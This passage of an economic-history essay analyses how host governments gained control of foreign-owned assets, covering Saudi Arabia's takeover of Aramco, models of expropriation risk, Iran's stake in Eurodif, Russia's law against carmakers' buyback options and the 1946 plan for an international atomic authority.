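In 1933 the Saudi king gave Standard Oil of California, now Chevron, the exclusive right to 320,000 square miles of desert for 60 years. In exchange he received a loan of $170,327.50, according to Time's *Shadow over Aramco*. The company found so much oil that it needed partners to develop it. By the early 1970s Chevron, Exxon and Texaco each owned 30 percent of Aramco, and Mobil owned 10 percent.

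The government earned its money from taxes and royalties, which can give a government much of a company's value without any ownership. In 1971 the oil-producing countries negotiated higher prices and raised their share of the companies' profits from 50 to 55 percent. The Persian Gulf governments' income rose from 86 cents to $1.24 a barrel that year, according to the magazine Resources.

### Yamani's policy of participation

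From the late 1960s Ahmed Zaki Yamani, the Saudi oil minister, argued for "participation", in which governments would buy into the oil business but leave the companies to trade and market the oil. McMurray (2024) writes in *Energy to the World*, a history published by Aramco, that Yamani preferred this to nationalization because he feared a price collapse. Yamani expected that governments that took over their fields and sold the oil themselves would all try to sell more. Frank Jungers, who negotiated for Aramco and later ran it, recalled that the government also wanted to learn about the shareholders' problems from the inside.

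The companies resisted, and in 1971 Jungers suggested that the government take half the profits from new fields instead of a stake in the whole business. But other governments were already taking more. Algeria took 51 percent of French oil operations there, Libya nationalized British Petroleum's holdings, and Iraq took over its Kirkuk oilfields. Yamani urged the industry to come to terms and "save as much as possible under the circumstances".

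In early 1972 the companies agreed to serious talks, and Aramco's lawyers wrote the first draft of the agreement. Yamani had asked for half of Aramco and the companies offered 20 percent, according to Arab News (2019). The two sides settled on 25 percent.

### The 1972 agreement and its price

The agreement took effect on January 1, 1973. The government's share was to rise in steps from 25 percent to 51 percent by 1982, according to McMurray, or by 1983, according to Resources. The companies could therefore expect to keep control for about another decade.

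The government paid for its share at "updated book value", which is what the owners had spent, less depreciation and adjusted for inflation. It excludes the profits they would have made from oil still in the ground. Suppose the owners' equipment has a depreciated value of 40, and prices have doubled since they bought it. Its updated book value is 80, even if the oil business that depends on it is worth 500. Libya and Iraq thought even this was too generous and wanted to pay only the depreciated value without the inflation adjustment, which is 40 in this example.

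Under this formula, the price of a stake depended little on how much oil the business produced. Abu Dhabi paid $152 million for a quarter of two concessions that produced about 50 million tons a year, according to Johns's *Oil affairs in Abu Dhabi*. Kuwait owed $150 million for a quarter of a business that produced nearly three times as much, because the companies had invested less per ton of output there, and much earlier.

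Saudi Arabia paid more than $500 million for its 25% stake in Aramco. After oil prices jumped, Time reported that Aramco was earning more than 50 cents a barrel after taxes and costs, on 7.3 million barrels a day. A quarter of that profit is about $330 million a year, so at that rate the government would recover its money in about 18 months.

### How events overtook the timetable

The timetable lasted less than a year. In September 1973 Libya took 51 percent of Exxon's operations there, and in October Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Arab producers cut their output and stopped shipments to the United States. The price of a barrel of Saudi light crude rose from $3.01 on October 1, 1973, to $11.65 on January 1, 1974.

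The jump in price made the rest of the oil business far more valuable, but it did not raise the compensation under the 1972 formula, which was based on what the companies had spent. In December 1973 Kuwait, whose parliament had never ratified the agreement, announced that it would take 60 percent of its main oil company. Yamani said that month that 51 percent was no longer satisfactory.

In 1974 Saudi Arabia raised its share of Aramco to 60 percent, retroactive to January 1. It had not yet agreed on a price with the companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *60% of Aramco Taken Over by Saudi Arabia*. The companies could still bargain over the price, but they had little room to refuse the sale.

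The government announced in February 1979 that it would buy the remaining 40 percent, and it signed the agreement in 1980, with financial effect from 1976. According to Arab News, the final price was never made public, though people speculated at the time that it was around $2 billion. Even if that sum covered only the 40 percent, it was less than four years of that share's profits at the rate Time had reported.

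### What the American companies kept

The companies accepted these terms because they expected to do worse by refusing. In October 1972, John Irwin wrote in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Irwin to President Nixon* that the compensation, "although not generous, is not confiscatory", and that the companies had limited leverage and had secured fairly stable access to oil at reasonable prices. A year later, Aramco carried out the embargo against its owners' own country, even though US senators accused it of disloyalty, because Jungers was sure that the Saudi government would otherwise nationalize it.

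The 1972 agreement required the companies to buy back as much of the government's share of the oil as the government wished, at a price that probably left them a profit. The government had little experience of selling oil, and this gave it a put option on its share. The companies kept a supply for their refineries.

The companies also continued to run the business. They still held all of Aramco's stock between 1979 and 1981, as the US Tax Court noted in a judgment reproduced in Tax Notes' *Tax Court Rejects IRS's Reallocation of Income Based on 'Aramco Advantage'* (1993). The government had bought the oil concession and its assets, and it kept Aramco on to manage them. It didn't take full control of the company itself until 1988.

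Aramco collected a fee of 25 cents a barrel for this work, according to Time's *Gushing profits, big tax breaks and divided loyalties*. At 8 million barrels a day, that comes to $730 million a year. In early 1974, the four companies' three-quarters share of a 50-cent profit was worth about 37 cents a barrel. The fee was therefore about two thirds of what they had earned as majority owners, before allowing for inflation.

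Access to cheap oil may have been worth even more. From 1979 to 1981 Saudi Arabia sold its oil for less than other countries charged for similar grades. Exxon bought about 2.2 billion barrels through Aramco in those years, so each dollar of discount per barrel saved it about $2.2 billion. The Saudi government forbade the companies to resell the crude above its official price, but Exxon passed about 80 percent of its Saudi oil to its own refining and marketing businesses, which could profit from the discount. The US tax authorities wanted $2 billion more from Exxon and $863 million more from Texaco because of this advantage, but the companies won in court, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exxon, Texaco Court Win Saves Them Billions in Taxes*.

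Once the discount ended, the companies were free to buy less. By August 1982 they thought Saudi oil was overpriced at $34 a barrel and had cut their purchases so much that the country's output was at its lowest in a decade. Saudi Arabia was considering other customers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Saudis may sell oil to companies beside Aramco* (1982). Yet the same four companies signed another contract in 1987, for 1.25 million barrels a day, according to MEES's *Aramco Majors Sign Five-Month Fixed-Price Contract with Saudi Arabia* (1987).

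McMurray calls this the smoothest transfer to national ownership the world had seen. Aramco has an obvious interest in that description. But the supply contracts give it some support, because companies rarely remain the main customers of a government that has simply seized their property.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon called the weakening of a foreign investor's bargaining position over time the "obsolescing bargain". Before it invests, the company can go elsewhere, and the host country needs its money and skills. Once the company has drilled the wells and built the port, it can't move them, so the host can demand better terms.

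Suppose a company must spend 100 to develop an oilfield that will then yield 200, with no further costs. Before it spends the money, it will insist on keeping at least 100 of the 200. Afterwards it is better off staying for any positive amount than leaving, so the government can raise its take from 100 to nearly 200. A company that foresees this will not invest unless something restrains the government.

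Aramco's history fits this pattern only in part. The king granted the concession before anyone had found oil there, and forty years later the world's largest oil producer was operating on it. But Aramco also needed enormous new investment in the 1970s, and a host government that needs further investment still has a reason to treat the investor well. One executive recalled that Aramco's capital budget grew from $40 million a year to about $5 billion.

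High oil prices let Saudi Arabia pay for much of this itself, so the companies' remaining advantage was mostly their skilled staff. In 1972 Saudis led only 4 of Aramco's 44 departments and held 12 percent of its management jobs. Jungers promoted Saudis faster, partly because he expected the government, as a part-owner, to demand Saudi managers. By 1976 Saudis held 46 percent of supervisory positions, and in 1984 Ali Al-Naimi, who had risen through the company's training programs, became its president.

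Training Saudis made the government less dependent on the Americans, but refusing to train them might have led to an earlier takeover. Jungers also tried to keep Aramco useful by taking on new work. Aramco built a system to collect natural gas that had been burned off at the wells. The government paid the estimated cost of $12 billion to $14 billion from its oil revenue. Aramco also combined 26 local power companies into one electricity network. The American owners had little enthusiasm for the gas project and opposed the electricity network, which they saw as a distraction from oil.

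The Saudi government had its own reason not to drive the Americans out, since it relied on the United States for protection. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Saudi Arabia to the Department of State*, the US embassy thought the Saudis might worry that the American economic interest in their country would shrink as the Saudi share of Aramco grew.

### Pricing the option to expropriate

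Schwartz and Trolle (2008), in *Pricing expropriation risk in natural resource contracts*, calculated what a government's option to expropriate an oilfield might be worth. Their government can exercise it in any month until the oil runs out. Its payoff is

max(G − C, 0),

where G is the present value of all the field's future profits under a state-run company. C is what the government gives up or pays to get them. It consists of the taxes it would have collected from the private firm, the compensation, and the cost to the wider economy when other investors lose confidence.

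In a numerical example, a field produces 10 million barrels a year for ten years. The private firm spends $10 to produce a barrel and pays 60 percent of its profit in tax, while a state-run company would spend $15. If the government takes over the field, it must pay $50 million in compensation for each year of production left, and the damage to its reputation costs it $1 billion. The interest rate is 5 percent.

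If the oil price stays constant at p dollars a barrel, the government earns 0.6(p − 10) a barrel by taxing the firm and p − 15 by owning the field. Ownership earns more only if p is above $22.50, because at lower prices the state-run company's extra costs exceed the profit it takes over. Compensation and lost reputation cost a further $1.5 billion if the government takes the field at the start, which raises the threshold to about $70.

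Schwartz and Trolle's model lets the oil price and its volatility change at random. They estimate how both behave from trading in oil futures and options between 1990 and 2006, then simulate thousands of possible price paths. Working backwards from the end of the field's life, they compare the gain from taking the field in each month with the expected gain from waiting.

The option was worth almost nothing under the market conditions of December 1998, when oil cost less than $11. It was also worth very little in October 1990, even though oil had reached $41 during the Gulf crisis, because traders expected the price to fall again. In April 2006 oil cost $78 and traders expected the price to last. The chance of expropriation within ten years was then 62 percent, after the usual adjustment for risk in option pricing, and the possibility changed the field's value as follows:

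| | Value if the government can't take the field ($ million) | Value if it can ($ million) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2,966 | 3,125 | +159 |
| Firm | 1,978 | 993 | −985 |
| Together | 4,944 | 4,119 | −825 |

The firm loses about six times what the government gains, and the difference comes from higher production costs and damage to the country's reputation. If the government auctions the field, it bears the firm's loss, because firms will bid $985 million less for a field they may lose. The government would do better to promise never to take the field. But once the firm has invested, the government may gain by breaking that promise, so bidders have no reason to believe it unless courts can enforce it.

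High taxes can protect a firm in this model, because they leave the government less to gain from a takeover. When the damage to reputation is small, the field is worth most to the firm at a tax rate of about 70 percent. When prices are high, a government that relies on royalties has more to gain from taking the field than one that taxes profit. If a barrel costs $10 to produce and sells for $50, a 60 percent tax on profit raises $24, as does a royalty of 48 percent of the price. At $100 a barrel, the profit tax raises $54 and the royalty only $48.

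*Resource Extraction Contracts Under Threat of Expropriation*, which uses data on 2,468 oil agreements in 38 countries, argues that even a well-designed contract may not prevent a takeover, because the firm doesn't know how much the government would suffer by breaking it. Suppose a firm's field is worth 100, and a government would gain 50 by taking it, before penalties. Nine governments in ten face penalties of 45, and one in ten faces penalties of only 10. The firm could deter all of them by offering 40 in extra taxes, and keep 60. If it offers only 5, it keeps 95 nine times in ten and loses everything otherwise, for an average of 85.5. It will therefore offer 5, and the governments with low penalties will expropriate.

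### A rule for a government that already owns a share

Schwartz and Trolle's government owns none of the field when it decides. A government that is already a part-owner has something to lose if a forced takeover damages the business. As an illustration, suppose it owns a share α of a business worth V. After a takeover against the other owners' will, only a fraction r of the value survives, because skilled staff leave or customers stop buying. The government also pays compensation P and suffers penalties S, such as lawsuits and lost investment. Taking the whole pays when

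rV − P − S > αV.

To keep it simple, this rule leaves out taxes and the value of waiting. If nothing is lost in the takeover and there are no penalties, r is 1 and S is 0, and the rule is the same as for an ordinary partner with a call option, who should buy when (1 − α)V is more than the price.

Suppose that 80 percent of the value would survive, the penalties would be 15, and full compensation would be 20 for the whole business and proportionally less for a part.

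| Government's share | Compensation to the others | Taking the whole pays if the business is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 44 |
| 25 percent | 15 | 55 |
| 60 percent | 8 | 115 |
| 80 percent | 4 | Never worthwhile |

A larger government stake makes a forced takeover less attractive, because the takeover would damage more of the government's own property. When the government's stake is as large as the fraction of the company's value that would survive a takeover, no rise in the company's value can make a takeover worthwhile. A state that hosted part of an international AI project would face the same comparison.

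Taxes have a similar effect, and for Aramco they mattered more than the shares. Time reported that royalties and taxes had reached $7 a barrel, while Aramco's profit was about 50 cents. Including its quarter of the profit, the government already received about $7.13 of every $7.50, or 95 percent. If a seizure had reduced the value of the oil business by more than 5 percent, Saudi Arabia would have lost money even without paying compensation. The companies also earned money from refining and selling the oil, but most of those businesses were in other countries, where Saudi Arabia could not seize them.

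The direct financial gain only partly explains why the Saudi government wanted the rest of Aramco. Ownership also gave it control over how much oil to produce and what to charge for it, and neighboring governments were setting an example it could not easily ignore.

The rule also helps explain why both sides preferred a negotiated purchase. Suppose, ignoring taxes, that the business is worth 100, the government owns a quarter, 80 percent of the value would survive a seizure and the penalties would be 15. If the government seizes the business without compensation, it ends up with 65 and the companies get nothing. If the companies agree to sell and keep running the business, the full 100 survives, so both sides do better than under a seizure as long as the companies receive more than 0 but less than 35. The companies can no longer hold out for the 75 that their shares were worth, because the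 government would get 65 from a seizure and only 25 from leaving things as they are. The companies can take their part of the 100 in cash, or as management fees and cheap oil.

Saudi Arabia could have nationalized Aramco without first buying a 25 percent stake, as Libya did with British Petroleum's holdings. By Trigeorgis and Reuer's test, the stake was therefore an option only to the extent that it let the government buy the rest on better terms than it could have had otherwise. The stake may have done so by giving the government time to learn the business and train managers, which increased the value Aramco would retain without the Americans.

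### When governments nationalize oil

*Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, 2011) examines nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and finds that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and when political institutions were weak.

They measured institutions by the limits on a ruler's power and by the level of democracy, and found the same result with both, according to their summary for VoxEU. The result also held when they compared each country only with itself at other times. This rules out the possibility that countries with weak institutions nationalize because of some other lasting feature, such as larger oil reserves.

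In the rule above, weak institutions lower S because a ruler who faces no independent court or parliament can take a company more easily. The US Tax Court thought that a legal challenge to Yamani's decisions in Saudi Arabia would probably have been futile unless he had clearly broken a contract or a law. The limits on the Saudi government came instead from its need for skilled staff, customers and American protection.

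The effect of oil prices on takeovers is harder to establish. The price is much the same in every country, so the evidence has to come from comparing different years. Several governments took over oil companies in the early 1970s, but they were also imitating and competing with one another at the time. Takeovers can also raise the price. McMurray describes how Libya's seizure of 51 percent of Exxon's operations in 1973 added to the uncertainty that was pushing oil prices up.

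In theory, if nationalization destroys value, the company should be able to prevent it by paying more tax when prices are high. *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (Guriev, Sonin and Kolotilin, 2007), an earlier version of the study, explains that such a deal isn't binding, because the government can't commit to leaving the company alone and the company can't commit to paying high taxes. *Profit Sharing under the Threat of Nationalization* (Di Corato, 2010) looks for conditions under which the two can still agree on how to share the profits when the government holds a call option on the business and the firm can't recover its investment.

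Kogut also found that partners bought joint ventures after unexpected growth in the market. But when partners have to agree on a price, growth usually leads to a purchase only if it makes them value the venture differently. A government that compensates owners for what they originally spent has a reason to buy even without that difference, because its gain grows with every rise in the oil price.

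A nationalization can also leave the government and the other owners worse off in total, even if the government gains. Suppose the government owns a quarter of a business worth 100. At the same rates as in the table, 80 of that value survives, and the government pays 15 in compensation and bears 15 in penalties. Its stake was already worth 25, so it gains 80 − 15 − 15 − 25 = 25. The other owners lose 75 and receive 15, a net loss of 60, so the combined loss is 35.

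## Options held against a government in Eurodif and in Russia

Saudi Arabia could press Aramco's owners to sell because the oilfields were on its territory. But when an outsider holds a right over something in another country, the government there may refuse to honor it. France refused to deliver enriched uranium to Iran, although Iran had helped pay for the plant that made it. Several foreign carmakers that left Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine kept rights to buy back their factories, but Russia has since passed a law that lets a court cancel those rights.

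### Iran's share in Eurodif

Eurodif was a company that enriched uranium at a plant in southern France. France organized the company, and several countries owned it. Enrichment raises the proportion of the form of uranium that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Slightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can be used in bombs.

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent $1 billion for the plant. MEES's *Franco-Iranian Loan Negotiations Pick Up* connects the loan to Iran's 10 percent shareholding in Eurodif. Iran held these shares through Sofidif, which owned a quarter of Eurodif. Iran owned 40 percent of Sofidif, and France owned the other 60 percent.

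A report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif* lists the other shareholders as France with 28 percent, Italy with 25 percent, and Belgium and Spain with 11 percent each. Counting its part of Sofidif, France had a 43 percent interest in Eurodif. But if France decided how Sofidif voted, it controlled 53 percent of the votes, a majority it had only because Iran held its 10 percent of Eurodif through Sofidif.

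Iran also joined a second consortium, Coredif, which the partners set up in 1975 to study future demand and build another plant if the results justified it. Iran owned 20 percent of Coredif directly and about 5 percent more through Eurodif. Coredif looks much like an option to expand, since the partners would pay for a study first and decide later whether to build the plant.

The Shah's government had also ordered enrichment from Eurodif. Iran was committed to that order and could not simply let it lapse, as it could have done with an option.

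### The dispute over the loan and the uranium

After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new government abandoned the nuclear power program. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Iran*, the government cancelled two French reactors that April, a few months after construction had begun. The French used the components in their own power station at Gravelines. Iran also cancelled its enrichment orders.

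Iran wanted its loan back, and the French companies wanted compensation for the cancelled contracts. The reactor builder Framatome won an arbitration award in July 1985, then asked the French courts to freeze the money France was due to repay Iran (*Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome*). Eurodif made a similar request. One issue was whether Iran's immunity as a state protected the money. *Islamic Republic of Iran and Others v. Société Eurodif and Others* (1989) still concerned that question ten years after the revolution.

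France repaid $330 million in November 1986, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The following May, Iran's parliament agreed to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, as MEES's *Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute* (1987) reported.

By July 1991 France and Iran were ready to sign a settlement, and Iran's foreign minister went to Paris to complete it. French newspapers said he asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. The French foreign minister did not sign, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*.

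They settled at the end of that year. The Arms Control Association reports that Iran received $1.6 billion in total for the loan and interest, and that the French firms received compensation, partly from an export insurer. Iran's return on the loan was therefore roughly 3 percent a year. American consumer prices more than doubled over the same period, so the $1.6 billion bought much less than the loan would have in 1974.

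Iran received no uranium. It had asked for delivery under the old contract, and France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif, but a French statement reposted by Akhbarboom says the 1991 agreements gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium. Sofidif could only sit on Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends.

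France could repay a loan without giving Iran anything of military use, but it could not supply uranium that way. Iran was already under Western sanctions by then. A right to buy a sensitive product is worth most when nobody else will sell it, but that is also when the supplier is most likely to refuse.

Suppose a country has a contract to buy fuel for 60, while other sellers charge 100. The contract saves it 40, and if the chance of delivery is 95 percent, the right is worth 38. Now suppose sanctions cut the country off from other sellers, and going without fuel would cost it 300. Delivery would then save it 240, but if the chance of delivery has fallen to 10 percent, the right is worth only 24.

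### What Iran had joined for

Surviving records of the deal show what Iran bought more clearly than why. Iran acquired a share, lent money, ordered enrichment and took part in plans for a second plant. It was also buying reactors, which would need fuel. It signed the contract for its first large reactors, at Bushehr, in mid-1976 and for the two French ones in October 1977.

Iran therefore had its place in Eurodif before it signed for the reactors. The dates suggest fairly strongly that it wanted an assured supply of fuel before it spent billions of dollars on power stations.

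The idea that the Shah joined to get enrichment technology or a route to a bomb has less support. A small share of a plant in France, held through a company that France controlled, would have been a poor way to get either. Iran's request for uranium in 1991 can't show what the country wanted in 1974, because the request came from a different government, which had first rejected the whole program.

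Iran's position also differed from the one Kogut described. Iran had a claim to some of the plant's output and a part in the next plant, but no evident plan to buy out the other owners. Eurodif is therefore weak evidence that states join projects to acquire them, though it is good evidence of how a host government can defeat a partner's rights.

The Arms Control Association reports that Iran sees France's refusal as proof that it cannot rely on foreign suppliers. But Iran had cancelled the orders twelve years earlier, so France could also argue that Iran was an unreliable customer.

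### Renault's right to buy back AvtoVAZ

Renault owned about 68 percent of AvtoVAZ, the maker of Lada cars, when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In May it sold the stake to NAMI, a Russian automotive research institute, for one ruble. It kept an option to buy the stake back "at certain times during the next 6 years", according to Autocar Professional's *Renault Group signs pact to sell Renault Russia, controlling stake in AVTOVAZ*. Luca de Meo, then Renault's chief executive, said the deal preserved the company's ability to return "in a different context". Renault also sold its Moscow factory, without a right to buy it back.

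The price of returning would be more than one ruble. Stolyarov and Marrow report that Denis Manturov, the Russian industry minister, said at the time of the sale that it would include whatever Russia invested in the meantime.

In February 2025, when talk of a peace deal raised the possibility that Western firms would return, AvtoVAZ's chief executive, Maxim Sokolov, said the company had invested 67.5 billion rubles in 2023 and 2024 and planned to invest another 45 billion in 2025. Renault would have to reimburse the full 112.5 billion rubles, or about $1.3 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Want to Return to Russia?* (2025). Renault said that month that it was very unlikely to return on the terms it had agreed.

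An owner that must hand back a factory for one ruble has nothing to gain from improving it, just as a partner facing a call at a fixed price has little reason to work for the venture. Requiring the option holder to reimburse what the owner spends on the factory removes that problem, but it lets the owner raise the exercise price by spending more, even on things the option holder does not want.

Suppose a factory is worth 100 to its former owner, who can buy it back for almost nothing. The new owner then spends 60 on replacing foreign parts with Russian ones. This work is worth only 20 to the former owner, who would bring back its own parts. The factory is now worth 120 to the former owner but costs 60 to buy back, so the gain from buying it back has fallen from 100 to 60. If the new owner instead spends 150 in the same way, the factory is worth 150 to the former owner and costs 150 to buy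 back, so the option is worth nothing.

AvtoVAZ has also had time to learn to manage without Renault. *Президент АвтоВАЗ рассказал, как заводу удалось сохранить лидерские позиции* (Mironov, 2026) reports Sokolov's claim that after the French managers left, the staff quickly restarted production and achieved engineering, technological and digital "sovereignty". Sokolov has an obvious interest in saying so, but if he is even partly right, Russia has less to gain from letting Renault return than it had in 2022. Renault's bargaining power would then have declined as in Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but after the investor had left.

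### Hyundai's expired right

Hyundai's factory in St Petersburg could make more than 200,000 cars a year. Hyundai stopped production there in March 2022 and sold the factory in 2024 to AGR Automotive Group, a Russian company, for 140,000 won, or $97. Hyundai recorded a loss of 287 billion won on the sale, according to Just Auto.

The sale included an option to buy the factory back within two years, a term Manturov had announced in September 2023 (The Korea Times, *Russian company to acquire Hyundai's local plant with buyback option*, 2023).

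By December 2025, Hyundai's option to buy back the shares had a month left. A person familiar with the company's thinking told Reuters, "It is not a situation where we can buy back the shares," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Hyundai joins foreign carmakers cutting ties with Russia for good* (2025). The war was continuing, and American and European sanctions were still in place. Hyundai let the option expire in January 2026 and confirmed this on February 2, according to Business Recorder (2026).

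In the meantime, AGR had been making cars at the factory under a new brand, Solaris, and in December 2025 it built a test batch for the Chinese carmaker GAC, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hyundai says can't buy back Russian plant as buyback deadline looms*. Chinese brands had also gained a large part of the Russian market since 2022, so Hyundai would have had to win back customers if it returned.

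Russia did not need to stop Hyundai from using its option. The purchase price may have been tiny, but using the option would have risked breaking sanctions and damaged Hyundai's business elsewhere. Both problems remained when the option expired.

A longer option gives the firm more time for a return to become possible, but it also gives the host government more time to change the rules. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance each year that a return becomes possible. The firm then has a 28 percent chance of being able to use a two-year option and a 62 percent chance with a six-year one. If there is also a 20 percent chance that the government cancels the option in each year the firm cannot return, those chances fall to 25 percent and 42 percent. The longer option is still better, but it loses far more of its value.

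### The Russian law on buybacks

The new Russian owners had reason to want these options cancelled. Vkusno i Tochka, the fast-food chain that took over McDonald's restaurants in Russia, lobbied intensely for a law against them, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Moscow Times' *Draft Law Would Grant Putin New Powers to Block Departed Foreign Companies* (2025). In May 2025 President Putin told the chain's executives that he had ordered the government to find a way to nullify such agreements.

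A 2025 bill would have let the Russian owner decide on its own whether to disregard the contract. The law that Putin signed on August 4, 2026 requires a court ruling instead, as Morgan Lewis' *Russia Moves to Terminate Repurchase Rights of Certain Exited Investors* (2026) explains. The law covers sales made after February 22, 2022 by investors from countries that Russia calls "unfriendly", which include the United States, South Korea, Japan and every member of the European Union.

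The court can cancel an option only if there are grounds of two kinds. Pepeliaev Group's *A buy-back of assets by foreign investors* sets them out in detail:

- The investor behaved in a way the law penalizes. Publicly supporting sanctions counts, and so does announcing a withdrawal from Russia, if the investor had no obvious economic reason to leave or seems to have been complying with sanctions.
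- The buyback price differs from the market value by at least 25 percent, or the new owner made investments without which the business might have shrunk or stopped.

Many of the carmakers' options probably meet both conditions. Companies that left in 2022 usually announced their exit, and a symbolic price is far below the value of any working factory. Even if Renault's reimbursement brings its price close to the market value, AvtoVAZ can cite the investments.

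The new owner or the relevant ministry can sue before the former owner has tried to use its option, but must first involve a government commission. The case goes to a commercial court in the Moscow region. Morgan Lewis writes that this court will generally have jurisdiction even if the contract provides for arbitration abroad. Pepeliaev Group describes a narrower rule, under which the Russian court overrides such a clause if sanctions make it unworkable.

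An investor that loses its option has a year to claim compensation from the new owner. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reports in *Путин ввел судебный механизм запрета на возвращение зарубежного бизнеса в РФ* (2026) that the court can refuse payment if the investor financed terrorism or extremism. In other cases the court can reduce the sum, taking into account the investor's conduct and what the new owner has spent. Morgan Lewis thinks investors are unlikely to get compensation in practice.

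Taken alone, the law is restrained, as Pepeliaev Group says, because the options stay valid until a court cancels them. But Morgan Lewis points out that the government commission could already forbid an "unfriendly" investor to use a buyback option, so the new procedure seems partly redundant. The former owners already needed the government's permission before August 2026 and still need it.

No company had used a buyback option by July 2026, according to Jin (2026) in *Ford, Renault, Nissan и Mercedes-Benz теперь смогут отказать в обратном выкупе заводов*. Mazda's option had expired in October 2025 and Hyundai's three months later. Renault, Ford, Nissan and Mercedes-Benz still had theirs, and Renault's contract gives it until 2028. Autonews' *Ушедшие автобренды не вернут активы в России. Путин подписал закон* also counted four carmakers with such rights when Putin signed the law. Later in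 August, the economy ministry drafted rules for the commission's opinions, according to BFM.ru's *Минэк подготовил механизм обратного выкупа российских активов иностранными инвесторами* (2026).

### How the law changes the option's payoff

A call normally becomes more valuable as the asset's price rises. The 25 percent test can reverse this. Suppose a former owner can buy back a factory for 80, the factory is worth its market value to that owner, and the court cancels the option whenever the price is at least 25 percent below the market value:

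| Market value of the factory | Discount at a price of 80 | Gain under the contract | Gain under the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 11 percent | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 20 percent | 20 | 20 |
| 120 | 33 percent | 40 | 0 |
| 160 | 50 percent | 80 | 0 |

Under the law, the former owner keeps small gains but loses large ones, so greater uncertainty can make the option worth less. If the factory is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, the option is worth 10 on average under both the contract and the law. If the factory is equally likely to be worth 160 or 0, its average value is still 80, but the option is worth 40 on average under the contract and nothing under the law.

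A real court might cancel fewer options than this, because it also needs evidence about the investor's conduct. It might instead cancel more, because the new owner's investments are enough to meet the second condition. Either way, the new owner has the most reason to sue when the factory has done well.

A company that buys its factory back could lose it again, because the factory would still be in Russia. On August 24, 2026, Putin signed a decree that allows the government to take over private businesses, Russian or foreign, if it considers this necessary to secure critical infrastructure, according to Morgan Lewis' *Russia's President Adopts New Decree on Forced Takeover of Businesses* (2026). A car factory may not qualify, but a returning investor still has to account for the risk. If a factory would be worth 100 with no risk of seizure, a 30 percent chance of losing it without compensation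 reduces its value to 70, so a buyback price of 80 would be too high.

Fiat and General Motors also disagreed about whether an option was valid, but neither could change the law or choose the court. The Russian state can do both, and it has a direct interest in AvtoVAZ because Renault sold its stake to a state institute. Morgan Lewis' *Russia’s Supreme Court Issues Guidance on Countersanctions* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court confirmed in 2026 that Russia's measures against "unfriendly" countries take priority over other legal provisions.

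### Why hold an option that will probably fail?

The carmakers still had reason to ask for these options. They were leaving anyway, at symbolic prices, and an option doesn't oblige its holder to buy. Renault had written off $2.29 billion when it suspended its Russian operations, according to The Moscow Times (2025). If AvtoVAZ were one day worth that much to Renault and the price were still about $1.3 billion, Renault would gain about $1 billion by buying it back. Even a 2 percent chance of this would be worth about $20 million.

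A buyer who may have to give a factory back should offer less for it, so the options were free only if they didn't lower the sale price. But because the sellers were in a hurry and could sell only to buyers the Russian government would accept, they probably gave up little in price.

The lobbying also suggests that the options were worth something, since Vkusno i Tochka would probably not have pressed for a law against them if it thought nobody could ever use them. According to Morgan Lewis, buyback options were common in the first exits after the invasion and became rare later, partly because the authorities began to require approval for them. So the later sellers may have wanted the options just as much as the earlier ones did.

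A company might also be paid to give up its option, as Fiat was by General Motors, but General Motors paid because it might have lost in court. A Russian owner that expects to win in the Moscow region has little reason to offer more than its own legal costs, unless the former owner can also sue it abroad. Morgan Lewis notes that many of the sale contracts are under foreign law and provide for international arbitration, but leaves open whether an investor could recover anything from the buyer that way. An award would be most useful against a buyer with property outside Russia.

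## The 1946 plans for an international atomic authority

France could deny Iran enriched uranium because the plant was on French soil. The Americans who drafted a plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946 expected this kind of problem. They assumed a government could seize any plant on its territory, whoever owned it, and tried to arrange the plants so that a government would gain little by seizing them.

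The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, and the American government needed a proposal to put to it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, gave the task to five consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. In March, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own and run the dangerous parts of the atomic energy industry. Historians usually call the report *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

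### What the authority would own

The authority would mine the world's uranium and thorium, refine the ores and hold the stockpiles. It would also own the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that separate the explosive form of uranium, and it would do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could run research reactors, produce radioactive materials for industry and eventually generate power, but only under license. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which the consultants thought would be hard to turn into bombs.

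The consultants rejected a simpler treaty, under which countries would admit inspectors and promise not to build bombs. Much of the work is the same for a power station as for a bomb, so inspectors would have had to judge what a government intended. But if only the authority could lawfully mine uranium or build a plutonium reactor, anyone else who did so would be breaking the rules, whatever their purpose.

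### Why hosts could take the plants

In 1946 the main American plants were at Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. If the authority had taken ownership and left everything there, other countries would still have depended on American goodwill. The consultants therefore wanted similar plants in other countries, and expected the authority's charter to specify where they would go. Military balance would come before cost in choosing the countries. Each host could choose the site within its borders and use the electricity or steam the plant produced.

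But each host would then have had a plant it could seize. The consultants did not think the authority could defend its plants against the host, and wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". Legal ownership would have protected the authority no better than it protected the oil companies in Libya.

The consultants also considered the possibility that a country might join in bad faith. They thought the plan was worth trying only if there was some real hope that members would keep to it, but they wanted the others to be safe if one did not. Their answer to seizure had three steps:

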